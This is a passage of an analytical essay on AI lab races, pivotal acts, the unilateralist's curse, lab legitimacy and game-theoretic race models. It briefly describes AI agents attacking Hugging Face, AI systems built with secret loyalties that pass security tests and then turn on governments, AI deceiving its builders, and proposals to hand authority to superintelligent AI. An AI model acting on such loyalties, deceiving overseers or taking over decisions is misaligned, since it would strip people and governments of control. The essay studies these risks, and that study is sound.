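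The pattern could change, and the past few years are weak evidence that it won't. People who expect a runaway think it will start once AI can do most of the work of AI research. Until then, they and the sceptics expect roughly the same thing: a handful of well-funded labs overtaking one another every few weeks. Data on leads would be strong evidence against a runaway only if they came from a period when AI was already doing most of the research.

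If one lab's models improved faster than before and its rivals fell further behind, that would suggest such a period had begun there. There is some evidence of faster improvement at OpenAI. Its o3 scored 147.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 that October, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 the following April, so the gain was about three times as large in the second half-year as in the first. But two half-years are too few to separate a trend from the timing of releases, and more money and more chips could have had the same effect. There is no sign of rivals falling further behind. By June 2026 Anthropic was level with OpenAI, and the Chinese models were about as far back as usual.

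The feedback may still be real, and it is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down. If several labs enter the loop together, AI could improve dangerously fast without any of them gaining control of the outcome. The index mostly compares released models, so a lab that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than outsiders realised, and a lead would grow most easily this way.

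### Pivotal acts

A lab with a temporary lead might try to make it permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that the first group to build a powerful and controllable AI must use it for a "pivotal act", which would stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that labs use to train their models.

The original definition is both wider and stricter. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a 2015 text defined pivotal acts as actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Delaying AGI by a few years would not qualify. One reader replied that it could, if the people who gained the delay also had a plan that used those years to achieve lasting safety.

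Yudkowsky wants something so drastic because building a safe AI does not by itself stop the next lab from building an unsafe one six months later. He also thinks no mild measure would be enough, because any AI strong enough to stop every other project in the world would be dangerous if its makers had got anything wrong. If he is right, the leading lab does get to decide how things turn out, but only by doing something that nobody would normally let a company do.

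In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that the first lab to build AGI should not shut down the others by force. He agrees that AGI could kill everyone and that an unsafe project will probably appear eventually if the world allows such projects to continue. But he says a lab will probably develop surprising abilities long before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and they can then help to bring in regulation.

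Most of Critch's objections concern the years before any such act takes place. A lab that plans to sabotage its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate its hostility to the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it. As the staff grows, employees will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan, and some will leave and tell others about it. Rivals who hear of the plan will fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they will hurry and take more risks to build powerful AI first. If the lab succeeds in building a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them. The AI they use to break into other people's computers might also be deceiving them.

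Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but that AGI labs should not be the ones planning to build them. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many states and companies could each contribute part of a safer world. His example is a much more secure internet, with a network of devices that would use an electromagnetic pulse to disable equipment running rogue AI. Such a process would be harder to coordinate, but it could happen piece by piece, and no single lab would have to frighten all the others.

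Yudkowsky answered that this only sounded gentler because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another reader said that people who favour pivotal acts imagine a world where most organisations do not share their fears, and that telling them the job belongs to humanity or the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it.

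Other critics doubt that safety comes from single decisive acts. One wrote that people mostly do not make complex systems safer through heroic changes, and challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. A defender replied that AGI is too new for the past to settle much, and that no natural force will make it turn out well if nobody acts. The critic answered that engineers make nuclear power stations safe through many layers of protection, although heroic firefighters might occasionally save one. Someone else asked why a leader with safe AI could not strengthen the world's defences, for example with vaccines and deterrence, and leave the other projects alone, but later admitted that less careful projects might overtake the safe one.

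Critch seems to have the stronger argument about companies. Yudkowsky is right that a shared process could be as coercive as a unilateral one, and right to ask for details. But given the data on leads, acting unilaterally looks hopeless unless the nature of AI progress changes. A lab with a two-month lead would have only that long to confirm that its most powerful system was safe enough to attack computers all over the world, and then to carry out the attack. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a reminder of how little the builders of such systems can take for granted. It also fits Critch's prediction that evidence will change minds, since it helped to change Amodei's. It is less clear that governments will respond in time, and most of Yudkowsky's pessimism is about governments.

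### What a modest lead gives

If leads remain short, the winner's position will be more like Ford's than an emperor's, but it will still be useful. A leader earns more from customers who want the best model, and can spend the money on chips and staff. Good researchers like to work on the most capable systems. Other companies watch what the leader does, so its precautions are more likely than most companies' to become common practice in the industry. Later sections consider how much influence labs have gained this way and whether outsiders could gain as much.

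The leading lab also learns things first. If a new model turns out to be good at designing weapons, the lab that built it may know this months before anyone else could show it. Critch's alternative to the pivotal act depends on someone having this early knowledge and being willing to speak up. Outside evaluators with early access could do it too, but they would need a lab to give them the model.

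A lab can use its lead to be more cautious. A company that is seven weeks ahead can add up to seven weeks of testing without falling behind. Anthropic's six-week postponement would use up almost all of a typical lead. But a serious safety problem could easily take a year to solve, and a lab that stopped on its own for that long would probably fall behind several competitors.

These benefits are much smaller than the founder's case usually assumes. In the break-even test above, leading lowered the risk of catastrophe by ten points. Suppose instead that only a decisive lead lowers it that much, that a lead has a one-in-five chance of becoming decisive, and that an ordinary lead lowers the risk by one point. The expected reduction is then 2.8 points (a fifth of ten plus four-fifths of one). If entry raises the founder's chance of leading by 20 points, the gain is 0.56 points, well below the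 1.5 points of added risk in the original example. A founder who thinks a decisive lead is much more likely can restore the case for entering, but then has to explain how the lab would keep control of an AI that was improving so quickly.

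## Can a lab judge itself the safest holder, and by what right would it hold control?

OpenAI's founders did not trust Google to build AGI. Six years later, in 2021, Dario Amodei, who had overseen research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues and started Anthropic because they wanted a safer approach, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Both sets of founders thought they would be safer holders of the technology than the company ahead of them, and both may have been right. But nearly every founder believes this, so outsiders can learn very little from the belief alone. Even a founder who was right would still owe some justification to the people who never agreed to that founder's control.

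### The case for "better us than them"

People differ in care and competence, and the differences affect other people's safety. For example, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes Anthropic's classifiers, programs that detect and block outputs that might help someone make a biological weapon. They account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users on some of its models. Some competitors have classifiers and others do not, and Amodei says companies are not required to keep them. If a company without classifiers took over Anthropic's customers, it would probably become a little easier to get a model's help with a biological weapon.

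Even some of the industry's harshest critics draw such distinctions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to International Business Times' *Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could Threaten Humanity*, Amodei told CNN that Coxon had nevertheless praised Anthropic as the most responsible company in the field. The praise is second-hand, but Coxon had just resigned in protest and had no obvious reason to flatter his former employer.

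A lab's own comparison with its rivals is less reliable. It knows its own precautions in detail but its rivals mostly through their products and accidents, which biases the comparison in its favour. A good record on biological weapons also covers only one kind of risk. A lab may have the money and technical skill to prevent misuse but lack the virtue to give up power when the time comes.

### The unilateralist's curse

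Suppose five groups are each deciding whether to build a technology that would in fact do harm. Each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that building it would be good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one group builds it is 41%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations like this, in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for all. When *N* people each have a chance *p* of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that someone takes it is

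1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Number of groups able to act | Each errs 5% of the time | Each errs 10% of the time | Each errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 36% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99% |

In the model, each person's estimate of the action's value equals the true value plus a random error. Nobody is selfish, and estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person would wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that someone acts rises to about 50%. The highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, even though the group's average estimate may be quite accurate.

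One of their examples is the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He resolved to tell nobody, and other physicists may well have made the same choice. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Rotblat was sincere and knew the physics, but he misjudged what was likely to happen if he kept quiet. A founder who says "better us than them" has to make the same kind of judgement.

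A person who knows about the curse can correct for it. Before acting, they should ask what the evidence would suggest if everyone else in the same position had decided not to act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a case in which good and bad actions are initially equally likely. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate of the action's value is above zero. If two people can act, the estimate should be above 0.54, and if four can, it should be above 1, which equals the standard deviation of the errors in their estimates.

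### How well the curse fits AI labs

The model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Founders would deny this, since they argue that the technology would be safer with them. But their estimates of how much safer contain errors too. Suppose that five founders each estimate how much they would lower the risk of catastrophe by leading, that none of them would actually lower it, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the most optimistic founder would then expect to lower the risk by nearly 12 points. The improvement in the original break-even test was 10 points, so an error of this kind could account for all of it. People also tend to overrate themselves, which would make the error larger.

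Errors may not be independent either. AI labs hire from the same small pool of researchers, who read the same papers and share many assumptions. If all five groups always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one would wrongly enter would fall from 41% to 10%, but whenever one did, all five would. The real chance is probably between those two figures.

The unilateralist's curse applies best to the first group to take a dangerous step. Anthropic's founders entered a field that already had several strong labs, so their entry did not decide whether anyone would build frontier AI. But new first steps keep arising, such as releasing the first model with some dangerous ability or first letting an AI design its successor without supervision, and it may take only one optimistic lab for any of these to happen.

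*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without society's permission has often turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to require general approval for every new idea, but it is less reassuring about extinction, because the historical record includes only mistakes that humanity survived. Even some of those mistakes were hard to undo. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

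The same arithmetic can also make restraint less likely. If a joint slowdown needs five labs to agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block a good agreement.

### Why sincerity is poor evidence

Everyone in the model means well, so asking whether a founder means well cannot reveal who has made the mistake. The question also does little to expose bad founders, because they have every reason to make the same promises as good ones. Suppose 90% of trustworthy founders and 80% of untrustworthy ones would promise to use AGI for everyone's benefit. An outsider who thinks a founder is 50% likely to be trustworthy should raise that estimate to only about 53% on hearing the promise.

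Amodei made a similar complaint about his competitors in November 2026, writing that some AI chief executives repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without doing anything different in their products, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Outsiders can reasonably ask whether Anthropic's own promises change what it does. A promise is better evidence of trustworthiness if an untrustworthy founder would find it hard to keep, for example because it lets outsiders block the release of a model. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would only partly meet this standard, because they could not block anything.

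A founder's sincerity is also weak evidence about whoever runs the lab next. Founders retire, fall out with their boards and change their minds, and their successors inherit the models and data centres.

### Good character and the balance of power

Most people behave decently most of the time. Much of what looks like good character may depend on their living among people of roughly similar power, whose help they need and who can criticise them, sue them or refuse to deal with them. Hardly anyone would give absolute power even to a neighbour they liked and trusted.

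A founder who gained a decisive advantage would gradually escape these pressures. The lab would no longer need its customers or allies, and it would hardly need its staff if AI did most of the work. Employees would have more to gain from agreeing with the founder and more to lose from objecting, so they would report bad news late or not at all. Even a founder who began with excellent intentions could then justify one harsh measure after another as necessary for safety, with nobody in a position to disagree. So much power would also attract people who wanted it for its own sake, and one of them might push the founder out.

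There is something wrong with a lab holding this much control even if its founder stays kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. On his view, a slave with a gentle master is not free, because the master could become cruel at any time and the slave could not stop him. If a lab could overrule every government, the rest of humanity would depend on its goodwill in much the same way. OpenAI's founders feared such an "AGI dictatorship" under Google, and later under one of their own.

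Dividing power also has drawbacks. High safety standards may be harder for several labs to agree on than for one lab to adopt, and the fewer labs there are, the more easily they could collude against everyone else. A balance among the powerful also does little to protect the people beneath them. Amodei describes a world in which several powers have strong AI and none can conquer the others, but each represses its own population, which has no AI to defend itself. To protect the public, a balance of power would have to include courts, voters and employees who could refuse a lab's demands, as well as rival labs.

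This changes what a lab must show to call itself the safest holder. A cautious lab that nobody can stop may be more dangerous than a slightly less cautious one that a regulator can shut down. The comparison in step three usually leaves this out, because founders compare themselves with other founders and treat the amount of power as fixed.

### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Anyone attempting a coup today needs soldiers and officials to help, or at least to stand aside. Many will refuse, and each person approached might expose the plot. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection.

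They describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Political or military leaders could replace their human staff with AI systems loyal only to them, then order those systems to do what people would have refused to do. The leaders of an AI project could also build systems with secret loyalties. Military robots, for instance, might pass every security test and then turn on the government once the army had deployed them. Or senior people in an AI project or a government could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use these to increase their power until they could stage a coup.

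Secret loyalties in its AI systems are the most worrying possibility for a private lab. A lab has no army, but it would not need one if a state's army ran on its software. The chief executive might not even have to be involved, since a few engineers with control over training could try to build in such loyalties.

Plotters would face obstacles. Armies may be slow to hand their weapons over to software. The plotters would also have to be confident that the AI was loyal to them and not pretending, at a time when labs have trouble making their systems do what they want. And if leads remain as short as they have been since 2024, no lab will have exclusive access to a superhuman ability for long, unless it has kept a much better model to itself.

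Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI projects enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would reduce a lab's control, but a lab that wanted to lead only to prevent a catastrophe could accept them without much harm to that aim. If a lab resisted them, outsiders would have better evidence of its intentions than any mission statement provides.

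### Amodei on companies like his own

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the groups he fears might use powerful AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI industries, and undemocratic countries other than China that host large data centres, in that order. He says this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to admit. AI companies control large data centres, train the best models and know the most about how to use them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Amodei thinks a company could use its products to brainwash its users.

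Amodei thinks that companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least look extremely suspicious. But he doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is enough for companies this capable. He suggests that they might publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or turn their products into propaganda.

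Amodei's reason for ranking companies below states may not hold for long. A state needs a large infrastructure partly because it needs many people to carry out its orders. He warns that AI could remove this need, and that a handful of people might operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. As AI improves, a company's lack of soldiers and officials will protect the public less. The company will still lack legitimacy, but that can restrain it only if other people are able to act on its lack of legitimacy.

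### Nobody elected them

The best surgeon in a hospital has no right to operate on a competent patient who refuses, even to save the patient's life. Similarly, a lab could be the safest available holder of a technology and still have no authority to decide how everyone else will live with it.

Amodei does not claim that authority. In November 2025 Anderson Cooper of CBS asked him who had elected him and Altman, and he replied that no one had, according to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*. He also told Cooper he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

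The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks discomfort is not enough. He argues in *Obsolete* that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build AGI at all, and that Amodei has made this decision for everyone else. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, brought together about 1,000 Americans to revise Claude's constitution, but companies that run such exercises decide whether and how to use the results. Lovely calls this little more than "market research". Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, likewise objects that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent.

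The greater the danger a lab believes it is imposing on others, the more it needs their permission. So a founder who wants to lead because AI is dangerous will find it harder to justify leading without consent. A founder could argue that nobody voted on electricity, cars or the internet, and that the world would be much poorer if inventors had needed a referendum. Lovely is also guessing when he says that people would reject AGI if asked. But Edison did not warn his customers that electric light might cause human extinction, while Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI does so within ten years above 10%, according to International Business Times.

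Elected governments could have stopped the labs and have not, which gives a founder only a weak claim to tacit consent. Governments often fail to act simply because they are slow or do not understand what is happening. The American government also cannot consent on behalf of people in Nigeria or Peru, who face the same risk of extinction.

### Amodei's offer of joint governance

In September 2026 Amodei told CBS that it had "always been very strange" for a private company to be building this technology, according to CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*. Asked whether he would give it up to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments." He worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. He then said he did not know about handing it over, but wanted some kind of oversight or joint governance by democratically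 elected governments. That same month he told CNN that the technology "belongs to all of us".

His worry about a single government is reasonable. A lab that gave everything to one state would strengthen an organisation that already has an army and a police force, and Amodei ranks even democracies as a greater danger than companies. Several governments could check one another and the lab.

The difficulty is that, if Amodei's forecast is right, Anthropic may make the most important decisions before any joint body exists. In a fuller transcript of the interview that Lovely quotes, Amodei says joint governance "would be the work of years", yet he thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as the following year. In February he had said that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, but that he would not do this today because legislation is so slow. Lovely concludes that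 Amodei would not accept being subordinate to any government or group of governments. That goes further than the evidence, since Amodei has asked for binding laws on frontier labs, including his own.

More charitably, Amodei may see Anthropic as the caretaker of something that belongs to others until they can take charge of it. A caretaker can hold power legitimately, but normally answers to someone in the meantime and has to hand over at a definite point. In the interview, Amodei named no body, date or event that would oblige Anthropic to hand over. He could strengthen the claim considerably by committing the company in advance to obey a joint body once a specified group of governments had set one up.

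### The November 2026 dispute

Two months later, the debate shifted from who should control AI to how much AI itself should control. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority over to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, they argue that when AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so would be irrational or even unethical.

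Mills also quoted a slide from several years earlier that surfaced in litigation and contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Lovely attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. In Lovely's longer quotation, the phrase appears in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for a better world in 5, 10 or 15 years. It could be a serious goal or a joke among colleagues, and is poor evidence of company policy.

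Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that society "should not be okay" with one. Earlier that month, Altman had said that losing all agency and control in exchange for a cure for cancer was a terrible sales pitch. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that belief in a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

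Amodei's statements about handing decisions to AI are mixed. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans, and described a possible economy in which AI distributes resources according to what it thinks is worth rewarding in people. In February 2026 he told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

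On 25 November Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, he distinguished between automating tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and letting AI govern people. He wrote that AI could help citizens settle disputes and make better-informed choices, but that they should keep making political decisions themselves. He also thought people should be free to keep doing some things themselves, even when AI does them more efficiently.

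The distinction is sensible, but a society can give up a lot of control one task at a time. Amodei wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times notes that he did not say where the limit should be, and that Anthropic's share-listing documents credit Claude with more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Engineers may still check and approve this work. But if the code grows much faster than the time they have to read it, their approval will be a weaker check each month, even if nobody decided to give up control.

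Both sides also tended to treat human control as public control. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would satisfy anyone who wanted humans to stay in charge, but it would also be ideal for the kind of coup Davidson and his co-authors describe. A self-driving car raises fewer worries because the passenger chooses to get in and the state decides whether the car may use the road. Lovely accepts that people might reasonably hand particular decisions to machines, but he objects to a small group of technologists making that choice for everyone, permanently.

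### Could law, markets or users supply the right?

How much legitimacy a lab gains by obeying the law depends on what the law requires. As of November 2025, CBS News reported, Congress had not required commercial developers to test their models for safety, so complying with federal law on this point took no effort. Company law allows a lab to do business, which is very different from authorising it to decide how society will change. Obeying the law would give a lab much more legitimacy if a public body could examine its plans and refuse permission.

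Deferring to such a body would make sense even for a founder who was sure it was wrong. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their paper, suggest that people who cannot settle a disagreement can escape the curse by agreeing on who decides. Even letting the tallest person decide would work, since that person is no more likely to be too optimistic than anyone else. A better rule is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws and democratic procedures, provided that the curse would lift if everyone did so. Bostrom and colleagues sum up the attitude as "comply in action, defy in thought". The founder can still argue in public that the institution is mistaken. But if the law allows every lab to go ahead, deferring to it won't stop the most optimistic one.

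Markets give a lab a legitimate way to earn money and influence. But a customer who pays for Claude has decided only that it is worth the price to them, and a catastrophe would also kill people who had never used it. Markets also give more weight to people with more money, and Amodei worries that AI will make this imbalance much worse. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American GDP, which would be about $600 billion today. Amodei estimates that Musk already had roughly $700 billion in January 2026. Amodei can imagine AI and related companies worth about $30 trillion, and personal fortunes well into the trillions. He thinks democracy depends partly on the economy's need for ordinary people, who could lose their political leverage if AI did most of the work. A lab's success in the market could then make it harder for the public to object to anything the lab did.

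Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms agrees to use a service, not to let its maker control a transformative technology. Even if accepting them did count as consent to that control, a lab with 400 million users would have the agreement of only one person in twenty worldwide. And if Amodei is right that a company could use its products to brainwash people, users' approval could not count as independent permission, because the company might have partly produced it.

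A founder could still appeal to necessity. If a dangerous technology is about to arrive and no legitimate body is ready to govern it, then whoever controls it will lack authority, and a careful lab may be better than a careless one. People accept this reasoning in emergencies, as when a passer-by breaks into a burning house to save a child without asking the owner. But the emergency justifies only what the rescue requires, and the passer-by has to leave when the fire brigade arrives. A lab that relies on necessity should therefore take no more control than is needed to prevent the danger, and should help build the institutions that could replace it. Nor can a lab rely on necessity if it helped create the emergency by speeding up the technology's development.

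## Does seeking control start or speed up a race?

A founder who enters the field to make a dangerous technology safer also becomes one more competitor. The newcomer has to hurry to catch up, and the leading companies may hurry to stay ahead. Step four of the argument is that entry removes more danger than this added competition creates. Nobody can rerun history without OpenAI or Anthropic, so much of the evidence comes from simplified mathematical models of races. These models show what a founder has to assume for step four to hold, but they can't measure how dangerous AI is.

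### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each can get there sooner by skimping on safety. The model uses these symbols:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, its skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and *µ*.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
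- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1.

A team's score is its capability, *c*, minus its level of safety precautions, *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The risk depends only on the winner's precautions, because the other teams never finish. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

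The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* is 1, a team with no skill that takes no precautions can match the most skilled team possible, provided that team takes every precaution. If *µ* is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the possible difference in skill.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the weaker chooses 0.5, their scores (capability minus safety) are −0.1 and 0, so the weaker team wins and the chance of disaster is 50%. The stronger team could win by cutting its safety to 0.7, and the weaker could then respond by cutting its own to 0.3. Armstrong and his co-authors calculate the Nash equilibrium, where the cutting stops because no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

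### How much safety the teams give up

If nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves, all the teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain, *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*, when

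*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

A team that knows only its own capability will choose more safety the more capable it is, since a strong team will probably win anyway. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way would be worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader can therefore deter the runner-up only by keeping *s* at or below Δ/*e*.

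| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster | If *µ* is below | Chance of disaster for larger *µ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | *en* | 0 |
| Only their own | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n* / ((*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | *e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) |

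With two teams and *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 if it knows nothing. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3. If the teams know everything, the winner's lead and safety both average 1/3. With five teams, these safety levels fall to 1/5, 1/6 and 1/6. The table gives the chance of disaster in these cases, then with half the enmity, then with capability three times as important.

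| Skill and enmity | Teams | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| *µ* = 3, *e* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case, because a team that can live with a rival's success has less reason to take risks to prevent it. This is a problem for step three, because the more strongly a founder believes that "we would shape it better", the harder it becomes to keep the race safe. In February 2016 Musk wrote to OpenAI's other founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A founder who fears what a rival would do with AGI has high enmity in the model's sense, and will give up more safety to stop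 that rival. A founder who merely thinks the rival is careless has a similar incentive.

Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster. If a third team joins the two in the first row and all of them know at least their own capabilities, the risk rises from 67% to 75%. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capabilities. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers an already small risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

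A founder who plans to be more careful than the other teams would have little influence on the race unless the new team is exceptionally capable or starts to take fewer precautions too. Suppose a third team that always takes full precautions joins the two ignorant teams in the first row, and those two don't change their behavior. The newcomer would win only about 4% of the time, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 48%.

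### Why knowing more can be dangerous

A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rival's has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. If it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind, it cuts safety deeply because doing so could decide the race. Learning that it is far ahead helps less, because the team can't raise safety beyond full precautions. At *µ* = 3, two teams without this information already take full precautions, so more information can only increase the danger.

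Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends partly on how much skill matters. With private knowledge, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, which means every team is weak. With public knowledge, a strong winner also takes big risks if the runner-up is nearly as strong. When skill matters a lot, close contests are more common than contests in which every team is weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous.

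Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that this result depends on the best score always winning. In their model luck also matters, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' scores and on *m*, the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and over 99% of the time if *m* is 50. In the case they illustrate, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6, where the same lead wins about 65% of the time. Below that, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from rivals who learn they are close. A false belief about a rival can also speed up a race. In the late 1950s the United States rushed to build missiles because it thought the Soviet Union was far ahead,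 then learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only four intercontinental ballistic missiles.

Labs have often lost the lead and regained it, so AI currently looks like a race with low decisiveness, in which openness about capabilities would probably help. But if a small lead could soon set off runaway progress, the original result would apply again, and OpenAI's plan to publish a shared measure of its models' progress could make closely matched labs more reckless. Armstrong and his co-authors did not model a different kind of information, which is whether rivals keep their safety commitments.

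### What later models change

The 2013 model also assumes that teams make a single choice, that safety always slows a team down, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But AI labs release new models every few months, and a lab in third place can have a serious accident. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors let the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, ignorant teams choose even less safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

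*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster but face the danger themselves. That suits a scandal that ruins one company. For extinction, the earlier assumption made by Armstrong and his co-authors is better. They give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, whoever caused it, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out.

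A shared disaster can also give rivals a reason to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing by both is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. In between, either pattern can persist, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Holding back is harder when firms can hide their progress for longer, because one can build a bigger lead before the other notices.

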